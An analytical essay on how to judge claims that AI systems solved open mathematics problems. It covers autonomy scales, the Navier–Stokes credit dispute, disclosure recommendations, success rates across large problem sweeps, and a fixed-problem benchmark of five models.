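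The published literature is a human contribution too. Carl Pomerance had used similar digit arguments in 2015 for a related question. When forum participants asked him about the new proof, he replied that a similar result should follow from his own method combined with a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof, and he soon wrote this up. So the right expert could have solved the problem quickly from existing work. This makes the problem seem less difficult, but it doesn't change who solved it.

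### Grading autonomy

A yes-or-no label for whether AI solved a problem leaves out most of the detail about what people did. The public wiki on AI contributions to Erdős problems, which Tao set up, sorts entries by what the AI did. It separates solutions AI produced alone from those it produced with people, and it lists literature searches and formalizations of known proofs under their own headings. This at least keeps readers from counting every entry as a problem solved by AI.

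The Google DeepMind researchers who built Aletheia proposed a finer scale in early 2026. Each result gets a letter for who did the work and a number for how significant it is. The letter is H for mainly human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work. The number is 0 for negligible novelty, 1 for minor novelty, 2 for publishable research, 3 for a major advance and 4 for a landmark breakthrough. If a system reproduced a 1977 proof without help, the result would get A0, and if a mathematician used a model to tidy up a great theorem, it would get H4. Announcements tend to confuse the two measures by presenting a theorem's importance as evidence that the system worked independently.

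The letter still has to cover very different kinds of help. Some results from the second half of 2026 are hard to describe with it, because people organized the work on a large scale but apparently contributed no mathematics.

### From one prompt to 10,000 agents

Most results in the October release are the simplest case, if each really came from a single prompt to a single agent. But a prompt can be just the problem statement or include three pages of advice. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the others received.

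It is harder to tell how much of the work Levent Alpöge did in his results with Claude. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that he "used" one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and the credit for the Riemann hypothesis goes to Alpöge working with Claude. Alpöge is a number theorist and could have contributed ideas at any stage. Neither a three-dimensional polynomial map nor 17 million lines of Lean can show whether he did. This doesn't affect whether the theorems are correct, and mathematicians rarely record which co-author had which idea. But anyone citing these results as evidence of what Claude can do alone needs more detail than "working with". The dated note at the end of Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces is more useful for that purpose.

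The Navier–Stokes result is at the other extreme in scale. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers gave separate groups of agents different versions of each Millennium problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others tried to show that they can break down. The researchers also set easier problems. For one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions of the Euler equations can break down without an outside force.

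That success persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. Later they used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and passed these on in new prompts. The group that found the proof, which ran around 10,000 agents at once, had received this kind of guidance. Dan Roberts of OpenAI told The New York Times (*OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*) that the researchers' role was "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

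Sébastien Bubeck adds that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. If that is right, every mathematical idea came from the agents or from papers they had read, and the claim of "no human ideas" holds on a strict reading. But in September people still decided which problem the agents should focus on, when to give up on the others and when to share findings, as the head of a lab would in a human research group. Software could probably take over much of this job, since Codex already did the summarizing.

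The agents also used far more computation than went into the October results. They produced about 130 billion output tokens (the chunks of text that models write) on Navier–Stokes alone. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That is thousands of times the top of the range that Leech and colleagues estimated for an average October result.

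### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on related problems for about a year, with several companies' models. The order of events matters here:

- 22 August: Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Euler equations can break down under an outside force.
- 28 August: OpenAI begins training its new internal model.
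- 1 September: OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and starts its agents on all the open ones.
- 5 September: The agents reach a proof for Navier–Stokes.
- 6 September: OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge.
- 7 September: Buckmaster announces the pair's results shortly before midnight.
- 8 September: OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes proof.

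In Buckmaster's account, he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was accusing no one.

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports his account of the conversations. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author, and that Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" turned out to be untrue. He also describes a remark about his career as a threat.

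Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof that would have Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that everyone on the team had acted with integrity. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a force. When TNW published its report, nobody independent had checked either account of the private calls.

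The pair's work helped OpenAI's system at least through the rumour about it. OpenAI and Altman both acknowledge that the rumour prompted the whole effort, and news that someone has solved a famous problem strongly suggests that the problem is within reach.

The similarity between the two approaches is weaker evidence than it looks. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but he accepted that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. That method goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a solution that breaks down. Until this summer, the outside force the combination produced was too rough for the prize problem, and the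 remaining task was to make it smooth.

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on this work. Groups that start from the same papers often produce similar proofs. But this route was an unusual choice, because most specialists were using computer-assisted methods. OpenAI says it assigned agents to every version of the problem, including the ones with a force, which explains the choice reasonably well.

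The possibility that the model had learned from the pair's drafts is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote on 8 September that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI said the next evening that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

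Those two months include August, when the pair made their main progress, so the second statement answers the most serious version of the question. It doesn't cover the earlier drafts. In *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, Buckmaster (2026) also questioned OpenAI's sentence about training the model since 28 August. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on secure machines without live web access. This bears on what the agents could read during those 88 hours, but a model can also retain information from its training.

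### Which records would settle it

TNW lists the facts that would help most: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether data from them was eligible for training, and whether OpenAI releases its agents' logs. The first two could settle the matter quickly. If the terms of the pair's accounts kept their sessions out of training, and OpenAI could show that it followed those terms, nothing in the drafts could have reached the model through training on those sessions.

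An outside auditor could use the logs to check which ideas people passed between the groups and whether any came from outside. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, which would take about 7,500 hours to read at ten seconds each, so the auditor would have to search them, for instance for distinctive notation from the pair's drafts. This could be done without publishing either side's files.

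For an ordinary result from a chat window, the whole conversation is usually enough to show how much a person contributed. It should include the failed attempts, since a list of the prompts that worked can leave out a lot of steering. A summary written afterwards is a poor substitute. OpenAI released its ten August results with a document in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished reasoning. Willison called the release decently transparent but wanted to see the prompts. Such a reconstruction may explain the mathematics very well, but it is weak evidence about human help because the company making the claim controls what goes into it.

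Running the system again is the most direct test of how much of the work people did. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this from two other things people call reproducing a result. Rebuilding the Lean files confirms the theorem, and working out the argument independently confirms that people can understand it. Only rerunning the original process measures what the system does with a given amount of help.

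OpenAI has said that its prompt for the unit distance problem succeeded in half of its reruns. This is informative, mainly because it limits how much selection can explain. If a prompt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

When $r$, the chance that a single run produces a correct proof, is one half, four runs give a 94% chance of at least one, so whoever picked the output had little to do. When $r$ is 1%, a 95% chance takes about 300 runs, and then someone has to find a correct proof among 300 outputs. Lean can check the outputs easily if each one comes with a formal proof. If a mathematician has to read them instead, the mathematician has done a good part of the work.

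The success rate is more useful alongside the number of reruns. Two successes in four reruns and 500 in 1,000 both give a rate of 50%, but with only four reruns the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 93%. The reruns also have to use the same model, with no access to the published solution. Their success rate reflects any hints in the prompt, and running the bare problem statement as well would show how much those hints helped. If the prompt succeeded half the time and the bare statement only one time in 200, the person who wrote the prompt would have contributed something important.

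The Navier–Stokes run cost so much that few people will repeat it. An exact repeat would also need both versions of the model and the same interventions at the same points. For a result like that, the logs are probably the best evidence anyone will get.

### What mathematicians asked companies to disclose

Mathematicians began to write down rules for this in June 2026, when a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, with recommendations for individuals, institutions, governments and industry. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to the Fields Institute's *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration*, the values it aims to protect include proof as the basis of certainty, results that people can verify and attribute, and the freedom of mathematical communities to set their own standards. Its recommendations are general principles,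 and details such as how to handle referee reports and co-authored papers remain to be worked out. Not all mathematicians supported it. A 2026 statement by the European Mathematical Society's executive committee, also titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, acknowledges a wide range of views among mathematicians and within the committee itself.

The more specific rules came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Tim Gowers, Martin Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality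 requirements.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* appeared on 29 September 2026, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to a survey. It recommends that a paper a responsible mathematician fully understands be treated like any other, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Its disclosure rules apply to results that the people who prompted the system don't understand. OpenAI's October release came a week later, and OpenAI says it drew on AGMAI's advice.

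| What AGMAI recommends | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Described it as "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts and at least a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time taken and the estimated cost | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro usage |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed on, and how the problems were chosen | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
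| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Released complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, and promised more |
| Search thoroughly for related ideas and cite them | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Fund the work of understanding the results, with independent nonprofits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

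OpenAI had little time to adapt a release of 722 papers, and it did more than it had in August. The missing prompts are still the largest gap for anyone who wants to know how much of the work people did. OpenAI published prompts for ten results, less than 3% of the 372 problems. Publishing the rest would also have been the easiest recommendation to follow, if most results came from a single prompt each.

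The rules depend on whether a person understands the result, and a result can be easy to understand even if a machine found it alone. Under AGMAI's scheme, a mathematician who understands an explicit example, such as the Jacobian counterexample, can publish it in the traditional way without having to release any prompts. This is sensible if the aim is to protect human understanding of mathematics, the group's main concern, but it means the rules don't cover some of the results that people are most likely to cite as evidence of what AI can do.

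AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI did not agree, saying that continued evaluation of its internal models was important, but it said it was working to release the model behind the October results. With access, anyone could give the model only a problem statement and count how often it succeeds. A fair rerun of the October problems would need the original version of the model, without web access. Otherwise, people will have to use problems that are still open, as FrontierMath Erdős does in a test that allows no human help.

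## Which problems were attempted, and how hard they were

Reruns measure how often a system solves one problem, usually one it has already solved. To learn how often it solves open problems in general, you need to know how many it attempted, and companies have often left that number out. You also need to know what sort of problems they were. A 10% success rate on questions that nobody has looked at since 1975 would mean something very different from 10% on the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

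### How many successes luck can produce

The formula for repeated attempts at a single problem also works for a list of different problems. If a company tries $N$ problems and its model solves each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$.

OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems for its October release. With that many attempts, a model that solves only one problem in 1,000 has a 98% chance of solving at least one. If it solves one in 10,000, the chance is still 33%. A company that attempts enough problems will therefore nearly always have a solution to announce, even if its model fails on 999 of every 1,000.

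A larger number of successes is more informative only if you know $N$, the number of problems attempted. At a success rate of one in 1,000, you would expect about four solutions from 4,000 attempts, so several hundred solutions would rule out that rate. Ten solutions could be a perfect record if the system attempted ten problems, or a 0.25% success rate if it attempted 4,000.

OpenAI did not say how many problems it attempted to get its ten August results. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of about 2%. The rumour deserves little weight, but it shows how much the missing number affects the cost per solved problem. If every attempt cost $2,000, the upper limit OpenAI gave for each success, 500 attempts would cost $1 million, or $100,000 per solved problem. In general, the cost per solution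 is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Failures may well cost more than successes, because a model can stop once it has found a proof.

### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. This was essentially the whole list, since Bubeck and colleagues had counted 685 open problems at the end of October. Nobody could have improved the result by choosing promising problems. Feng and colleagues describe what happened to the answers:

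1. Aletheia's own checker, which reads proofs in ordinary language, let through candidate answers to 212 of the 700 problems.
2. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.
3. Fifty of the 63 correct answers relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended, and that reading often made the problem trivial. That left 13.
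4. Nine of the 13 problems already had published solutions, so only four of the answers were new.

The third step of this study is more instructive than the flawed proofs, because it shows that almost four fifths of the correct proofs answered the wrong question. A proof checker would not have removed them, because they were valid proofs. Counting every correct proof as a solved problem would have given a total of 63, about 16 times the number of new results.

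Sources give different figures for the last step. Jiang and colleagues report five new solutions and eight from the literature. The current count is four. Liu also gives four, as does *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on formalizing research papers automatically.

Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving statements. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and the 700 include an unknown number of problems that weren't really open. Four out of 700, or 0.6%, is a fair estimate of how often the system produced something new. Aletheia could prove statements by itself more often than that, probably between 0.6% and 1.9% of the time, because for some of the other nine, such as #1089, it wrote out an argument without opening the paper that contained the answer.

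### 353 statements in Lean

George Tsoukalas and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried a different method in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026). Their agent attempted 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and had to produce proofs in Lean, so nobody had to read through many wrong ones. It resolved nine statements (2.5%), but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously settled. Four is roughly 1% of 353, although statements and problems aren't quite the same unit.

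The formal method got rid of the flawed proofs but not the misread questions. It also restricted the sample, because the agent could only attempt problems that someone had already translated into Lean, and people probably translate short, clearly posed ones first.

According to backlist's *AI-driven formal proof search for open Erdős problems*, the cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If this means per problem attempted, and the figure was $300, the whole search cost about $106,000, or about $12,000 for each resolved statement and $26,000 for each problem that was clearly settled.

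### 372 out of about 4,000

OpenAI's October release covers the largest number of attempted problems so far. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports the company's figure of about 4,000 problems attempted, compared with 372 sets of related results, a ratio of 9.3%. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 5.9% of everything it tried. Solutions to special cases account for another 2.5%.

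| Sweep | Attempted | Broad count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 problems | 13 correct answers (1.9%) | 4 new solutions (0.6%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 resolved (2.5%) | 4 problems clearly settled (about 1%) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 372 with some result (9.3%) | about 234 claimed as fully solved (5.9%) |

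By the stricter counts, the rate rose about tenfold in ten months, but this is a rough estimate because the models had different budgets and the three lists have little in common. The October problems were probably also harder on average, since they included well-known conjectures from most areas of mathematics.

The October figures have also had less outside scrutiny than Aletheia's. At Google DeepMind, checks on meaning and novelty cut 63 correct proofs to four. Similar checks would likely reduce OpenAI's 234 full solutions too, but nobody has measured by how much. A proportional cut would leave about 15, which seems far too low because many of OpenAI's problems are named conjectures that specialists interpret the same way and whose literature they know.

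Another difficulty is that OpenAI chose the problems. A list of 4,000 problems that its staff thought promising would give a higher success rate than 4,000 chosen at random. Leech and colleagues note that 9.3% is much lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company's models presumably didn't get worse, so the two figures must come from quite different sets of problems or different ways of counting. A success rate depends on both the model and the list of problems, and quoting it without the list makes it sound like a property of the model alone.

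An average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. With a rate of 9.3%, every problem might have had the same small chance of being solved, or the model might have been able to solve a tenth of the list reliably and none of the rest. A second run on the roughly 3,600 failures would produce about 340 more solutions in the first case and none in the second. The truth is probably in between. The unit distance prompt, for example, worked in half of OpenAI's reruns. The distribution affects how many more results someone could get by paying for more attempts.

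Failed attempts also raise the cost of a solution, though not by much in absolute terms. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates from nine AI solutions with usable data that the computation for a successful solution cost $110 on average. If failures cost the same, a 5.9% success rate makes that about $1,900 per full solution. Writing the proof in Lean costs more than finding it, averaging $940 across 49 problems. Binder calls these estimates highly uncertain because companies publish so little, and he treats the Navier–Stokes proof, at $2.7 million, as an outlier. For comparison, he assumes that solving such a problem would take a person at least as long as an average paper, about 0.37 years of full-time work. Even if the $1,900 estimate is ten times too low, the computation for a full solution costs less than a mathematician's salary for that time.

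### Why a problem's age says little

How long a problem has been open is evidence of its difficulty only if people were working on it. Announcements usually mention a problem's age as if it measured how hard people had tried. Suppose each serious attempt on an easy problem has a 50% chance of success. After ten attempts, only about one easy problem in 1,000 would still be open, so ten failed attempts are good evidence that a problem is hard. If nobody has made a serious attempt, even an easy problem will still be open, regardless of its age.

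Even well-studied problems often stay open for decades. Binder finds that mathematicians resolved about 1% of the 300 most-discussed open problems each year from 1975 to 2025. At that rate, a problem has a 61% chance of staying open for 50 years, and half of all problems stay open for more than 69. Being fifty years old therefore hardly distinguishes a conjecture from the others on that list.

Before AI systems became involved, people were already solving Erdős problems much faster than famous ones. The status of 111 problems changed to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. That is about 67 a year, or roughly a tenth of the problems that were open that autumn. Some of these changes only recorded old solutions, and people clear a backlog when a new website launches. But even if half the changes had those causes, people were still solving Erdős problems about five times as fast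 as the famous ones. The obvious explanation is that nobody had tried to solve many of them before.

Bloom expected the collection to contain many easy problems when he built the site. He hoped that modern methods would "clear up many of these more obscure problems", as Quanta Magazine quotes him, and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones that mark the limits of what mathematicians know. He criticized the use of Erdős problems as a yardstick for AI because they range from minor curiosities to central questions, and a count of solved problems gives each the same weight. A model could add twenty to its total without solving any that specialists had worked on.

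But he called three later solutions, to #90, #146 and #183, a watershed. Problem #90 is the unit distance problem, whose solution Quanta Magazine describes as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Problem #146 is to determine how many edges a graph can have without containing a given bipartite graph of a certain type. In Problem #183, you colour every edge of a complete graph with one of $k$ colours and try to avoid a triangle of a single colour. The problem is to determine how fast the largest graph for which this is possible grows with $k$. Specialists in combinatorics had worked on all three, so neglect can't explain why they were still open.

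Bloom's change of mind is good evidence because he had been so sceptical and knows the list better than anyone. But it concerns only three named problems. AI systems have solved many others on the same site, and most of those could still be the easy material he had in mind.

### Binder's ranking of open problems

To look beyond Erdős problems, Binder ranked open problems from all of mathematics by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. He built the ranking from zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, with help from Anthropic's Fable model. By December 2026, AI systems or people using them heavily had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. Mathematicians resolved fewer than that in total from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and 2008, and the old average was about half a problem every six months.

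| Rank | Resolved per year, 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 | 32% |

As Binder says, several of the 32 proofs could be wrong without changing the overall conclusion. If ten were wrong, the remaining 22 would still be more than five times the old annual record, in half the time.

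The five successes in the top ten may be due to chance. If every problem on the list had a one-in-three chance of being solved, at least five of any given ten would be solved about a fifth of the time. The success rate for the top 30 is 30%, almost the same as for the lower groups. Companies may also have put extra effort into the most famous problems, as OpenAI did when it moved agents to Navier–Stokes.

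Mathematicians resolved the ten most-discussed problems about as often as those ranked in the hundreds, so their success rate is flat across the ranking, as it is for AI systems. Either fame has little to do with difficulty, or famous problems are harder but attract enough extra work to make up for it. In both cases, the AI rate would be flat whether or not AI systems struggle with the hardest problems in each group, so we can't tell from the ranking whether they solve hard problems as readily as easy ones.

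Counting mentions has other weaknesses:

- A problem with a memorable name is easier to count than an equally important one that authors describe in a sentence.
- Papers often mention a conjecture because they assume it. Many number theorists who cited the Riemann hypothesis were proving what would follow from it.
- Someone has to decide what counts as resolved. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is false as usually stated but still open in two dimensions.

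Binder counts problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance along with those that AI systems solved alone. The most famous entry, the Riemann hypothesis, is Alpöge's work with Claude. The Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square array of 1s and −1s that mathematicians had sought for two decades, is another joint result. Liu reports that Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle found it in August with Claude's assistance, along with matrices for the other 11 unknown orders below 2,000. The 32 problems therefore measure how much faster mathematics moves now that people have these tools. The number of famous problems that a model can solve from a bare statement must be smaller.

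### Counterexamples and general proofs

In the summer of 2026, people suspected that AI systems were mainly good at finding counterexamples. A model can try an enormous number of candidates, and both the unit distance and the Jacobian results were disproofs. If the suspicion were right, AI systems would mainly be solving open problems where the conjecture is false.

Binder's larger sample doesn't support this. Among the top 300, about one AI result in five is an explicit counterexample, compared with one in four for the problems that people resolved over the previous decade. Disproofs of any kind account for about a third of each group. Explicit counterexamples also make up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release (78 of 372 problems), but this isn't independent confirmation, since some results appear in both counts.

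The gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI systems find fewer counterexamples than people do. At the historical rate, people would have resolved about 35 of the top 300 in a decade. With a sample that small, the true share of counterexamples among human results could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The AI figure is well inside that range, so there is no sign of a preference in either direction.

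### Other yardsticks

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance rather than by how often they are mentioned. Language models from four families compare two problems at a time. A statistical model combines their choices into a ranking of 1,273 problems, and the site lists the top 500. Number theory and arithmetic geometry have 117 entries, while combinatorics and discrete geometry, where most Erdős problems belong, have only 34. According to the site, the ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast of what will be solved next.

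Leech and colleagues found 90 of the October release's results among the top 500 problems in this ranking. OpenAI can't have attempted more than all 500, so its success rate on them was at least 18%, about double its overall rate. On the other problems it attempted, the rate was at most about 8%. If this is right, the model did better on the important problems than on the rest, which is the opposite of what you would expect from a system that mainly solves trivial questions.

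A few caveats apply. The 90 may include special cases. ProofAtlas sometimes ranks a problem and its generalization separately, so one theorem can account for two entries. OpenAI may have spent more on famous problems, as it apparently did for the theorem on the zeta function. A language model's rating of a problem's importance probably depends on how much people have written about it, so this ranking isn't fully independent of Binder's.

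Lists of open problems that predate the AI results avoid some of these difficulties. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers several, including Hilbert's problems, Smale's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. It calls the rate of solutions on such lists a crude metric, and concludes that mathematical discovery has probably accelerated but that this is hard to benchmark. The lists' main advantage is that nobody chose the problems with a language model in mind. But most of the lists are short, and each reflects its author's taste.

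### Whether AI still picks easy problems

In 2025, critics who said that AI only solved easy problems were mostly right. Saying that AI "picks" easy problems was slightly unfair to Aletheia, which ran on the whole list, but when a weak solver tries 700 problems, the ones it solves are bound to be the easiest for it. The results fitted that description. Liu says that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős solutions of January 2026 as low-hanging fruit, and he describes #728 as open but minor.

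The criticism will always be true in one sense, because any problem a system solves is easier for it than the ones it fails to solve. OpenAI's model failed on about nine tenths of the problems on its October list. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and the best of five models solved 3% of them, under a much stricter test that the next section describes.

The more interesting version of the criticism, that AI systems solve only the problems mathematicians have neglected, was reasonable at the start of 2026 but is wrong now. Binder's ranking is a poor measure of difficulty but quite a good measure of neglect, because a problem that hundreds of papers mention has had people's attention. If AI systems depended on neglected problems, their success rate should fall towards the top of the ranking, but it was 30% for the top 30 problems and 32% for the other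 270.

Nobody can yet say what separates the problems that AI systems solve from those they don't. The problems' age and fame don't explain the difference, and neither does a tendency to find counterexamples. The best evidence would come from the roughly 3,600 problems on OpenAI's list that produced no published result. If mathematicians knew which problems these were, they could compare them with the 372 and see whether, for example, the failures needed longer proofs or belonged to fields with less literature to build on.

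## Tests on problems fixed in advance

Companies rarely publish their failures, but researchers can get a complete record by choosing the problems first and reporting every result. In a benchmark, they fix the problems, a budget and a scaffold (the software around the model), then run every model under the same rules.

Testing on problems fixed in advance removes most of the weaknesses that Tao found in the public evidence. Testers can't hide failures, because readers know which problems were on the list, and they can't leave out the cost, because the budget is part of the rules. If the model works alone, nobody can steer it. Adamczewski and Bloom add a benefit that Tao didn't list, which is that readers can compare several models on the same problems.

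Overlap with the literature is harder to remove. If the problems really are open, a model can't copy a complete solution, but it can still succeed by making a small change to a published method. Even famously difficult problems are sometimes solved by a small change that everyone had missed, and experts may need a long time to tell such a change from a significant new idea.

### The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős

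Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that his site still listed as open in August. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty. Mathematicians have worked hard on most of the chosen problems in recent decades. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

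Bloom calls the selection personal and subjective, and it leans towards his own favourite topics as well as Erdős's. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one good idea might settle several of them. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find how many colours you need to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the selection lists each value as a separate conjecture, so proving one would disprove the other two and add three to a model's score.

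Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation in Lean and the proof passes Comparator, the checker for untrusted proofs. The agent has no internet access, but it can use Lean and computer algebra software, start sub-agents, keep notes, and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The more elaborate features may not matter much, since in an earlier test on a different set of conjectures, neither the sub-agents and notes nor the papers made an agent more accurate than a basic one.

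### Two out of 68

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. It disproved #74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved #126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) resolved none.

Astra nearly had a third success. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. With nearly double the intended budget, Astra disproved #1, a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The disproof cost $405 at the real prices, above the $300 limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. This doesn't fully correct the pricing error, because the budget tool still showed about $140 available when Astra had spent $300 at the real prices. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had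 shown the true budget.

Two successes are too few to give a precise success rate. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which two or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{68}{i}p^i(1-p)^{68-i}=0.025.$$

This gives an upper end of about 10.2%. The lower end, about 0.4%, is the rate at which two or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time. So Astra's true rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from one in 280 to one in ten. The calculation treats the conjectures as independent, which the Sidon problems may not be, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

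The cost per resolution is equally uncertain. Sixty-eight attempts at $300 each come to about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per resolution. Using the two ends of the interval gives a range from about $3,000 to over $80,000.

The score of 2 against 0 is also weak evidence that Astra is better than any particular rival. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depends only on the problems that exactly one of them solved, and Astra solved both of the two. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be a coin toss, so Astra would win both a quarter of the time. Astra would need five wins out of five to bring that probability below 5%.

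Comparing all five models helps a little. If they were equally good, Astra would get both successes only one time in 25. But some model would get both one time in five, and people would have been just as quick to call that model the leader.

### What the repeated attempts add

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra many more times on the same conjectures, with larger budgets and different versions of the agent. They report these runs separately and don't count them towards the score. The table lists every conjecture that Astra resolved, along with its attempts in the benchmark run.

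| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. About $20,000 of that went to the benchmark run, so the other three conjectures cost roughly $67,000 each.

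Astra's success rate varied greatly between conjectures, which the average doesn't show. It solved two conjectures on every attempt, but all 172 of its attempts on 56 others failed, with two to five attempts on each. Astra might still be able to solve a few of the 56. It solved #548 in one of three attempts, and a problem with that success rate has a 30% chance of remaining unsolved after three attempts. But if three of the 56 had that success rate, the chance of all three remaining unsolved would be only about 3%. At these budgets, simply making more attempts would probably not have given Astra many more solutions.

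The repeats also make the comparison between models more convincing. Astra solved #74 in five out of five attempts and #126 in three out of three, always for less than $300. These counts leave out the benchmark run, which is the reason for looking at these two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed its one attempt at each. If Sol were as good as Astra at #74, the one failure in six attempts would be Sol's one time in six. For #126 the figure is one in four, so both would happen one time in 24, or about 4%. The same calculation applies to each of the other three models. This is fairly good evidence that Astra is better at these two problems, although some of its extra runs used a different agent.

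A benchmark score also depends heavily on the budget. With a limit of $150, Astra would have solved #74 at most half as often and #126 not at all. The cheapest solutions to the other three conjectures exceeded the actual limit by only $63 to $317.

### How new the five solutions are

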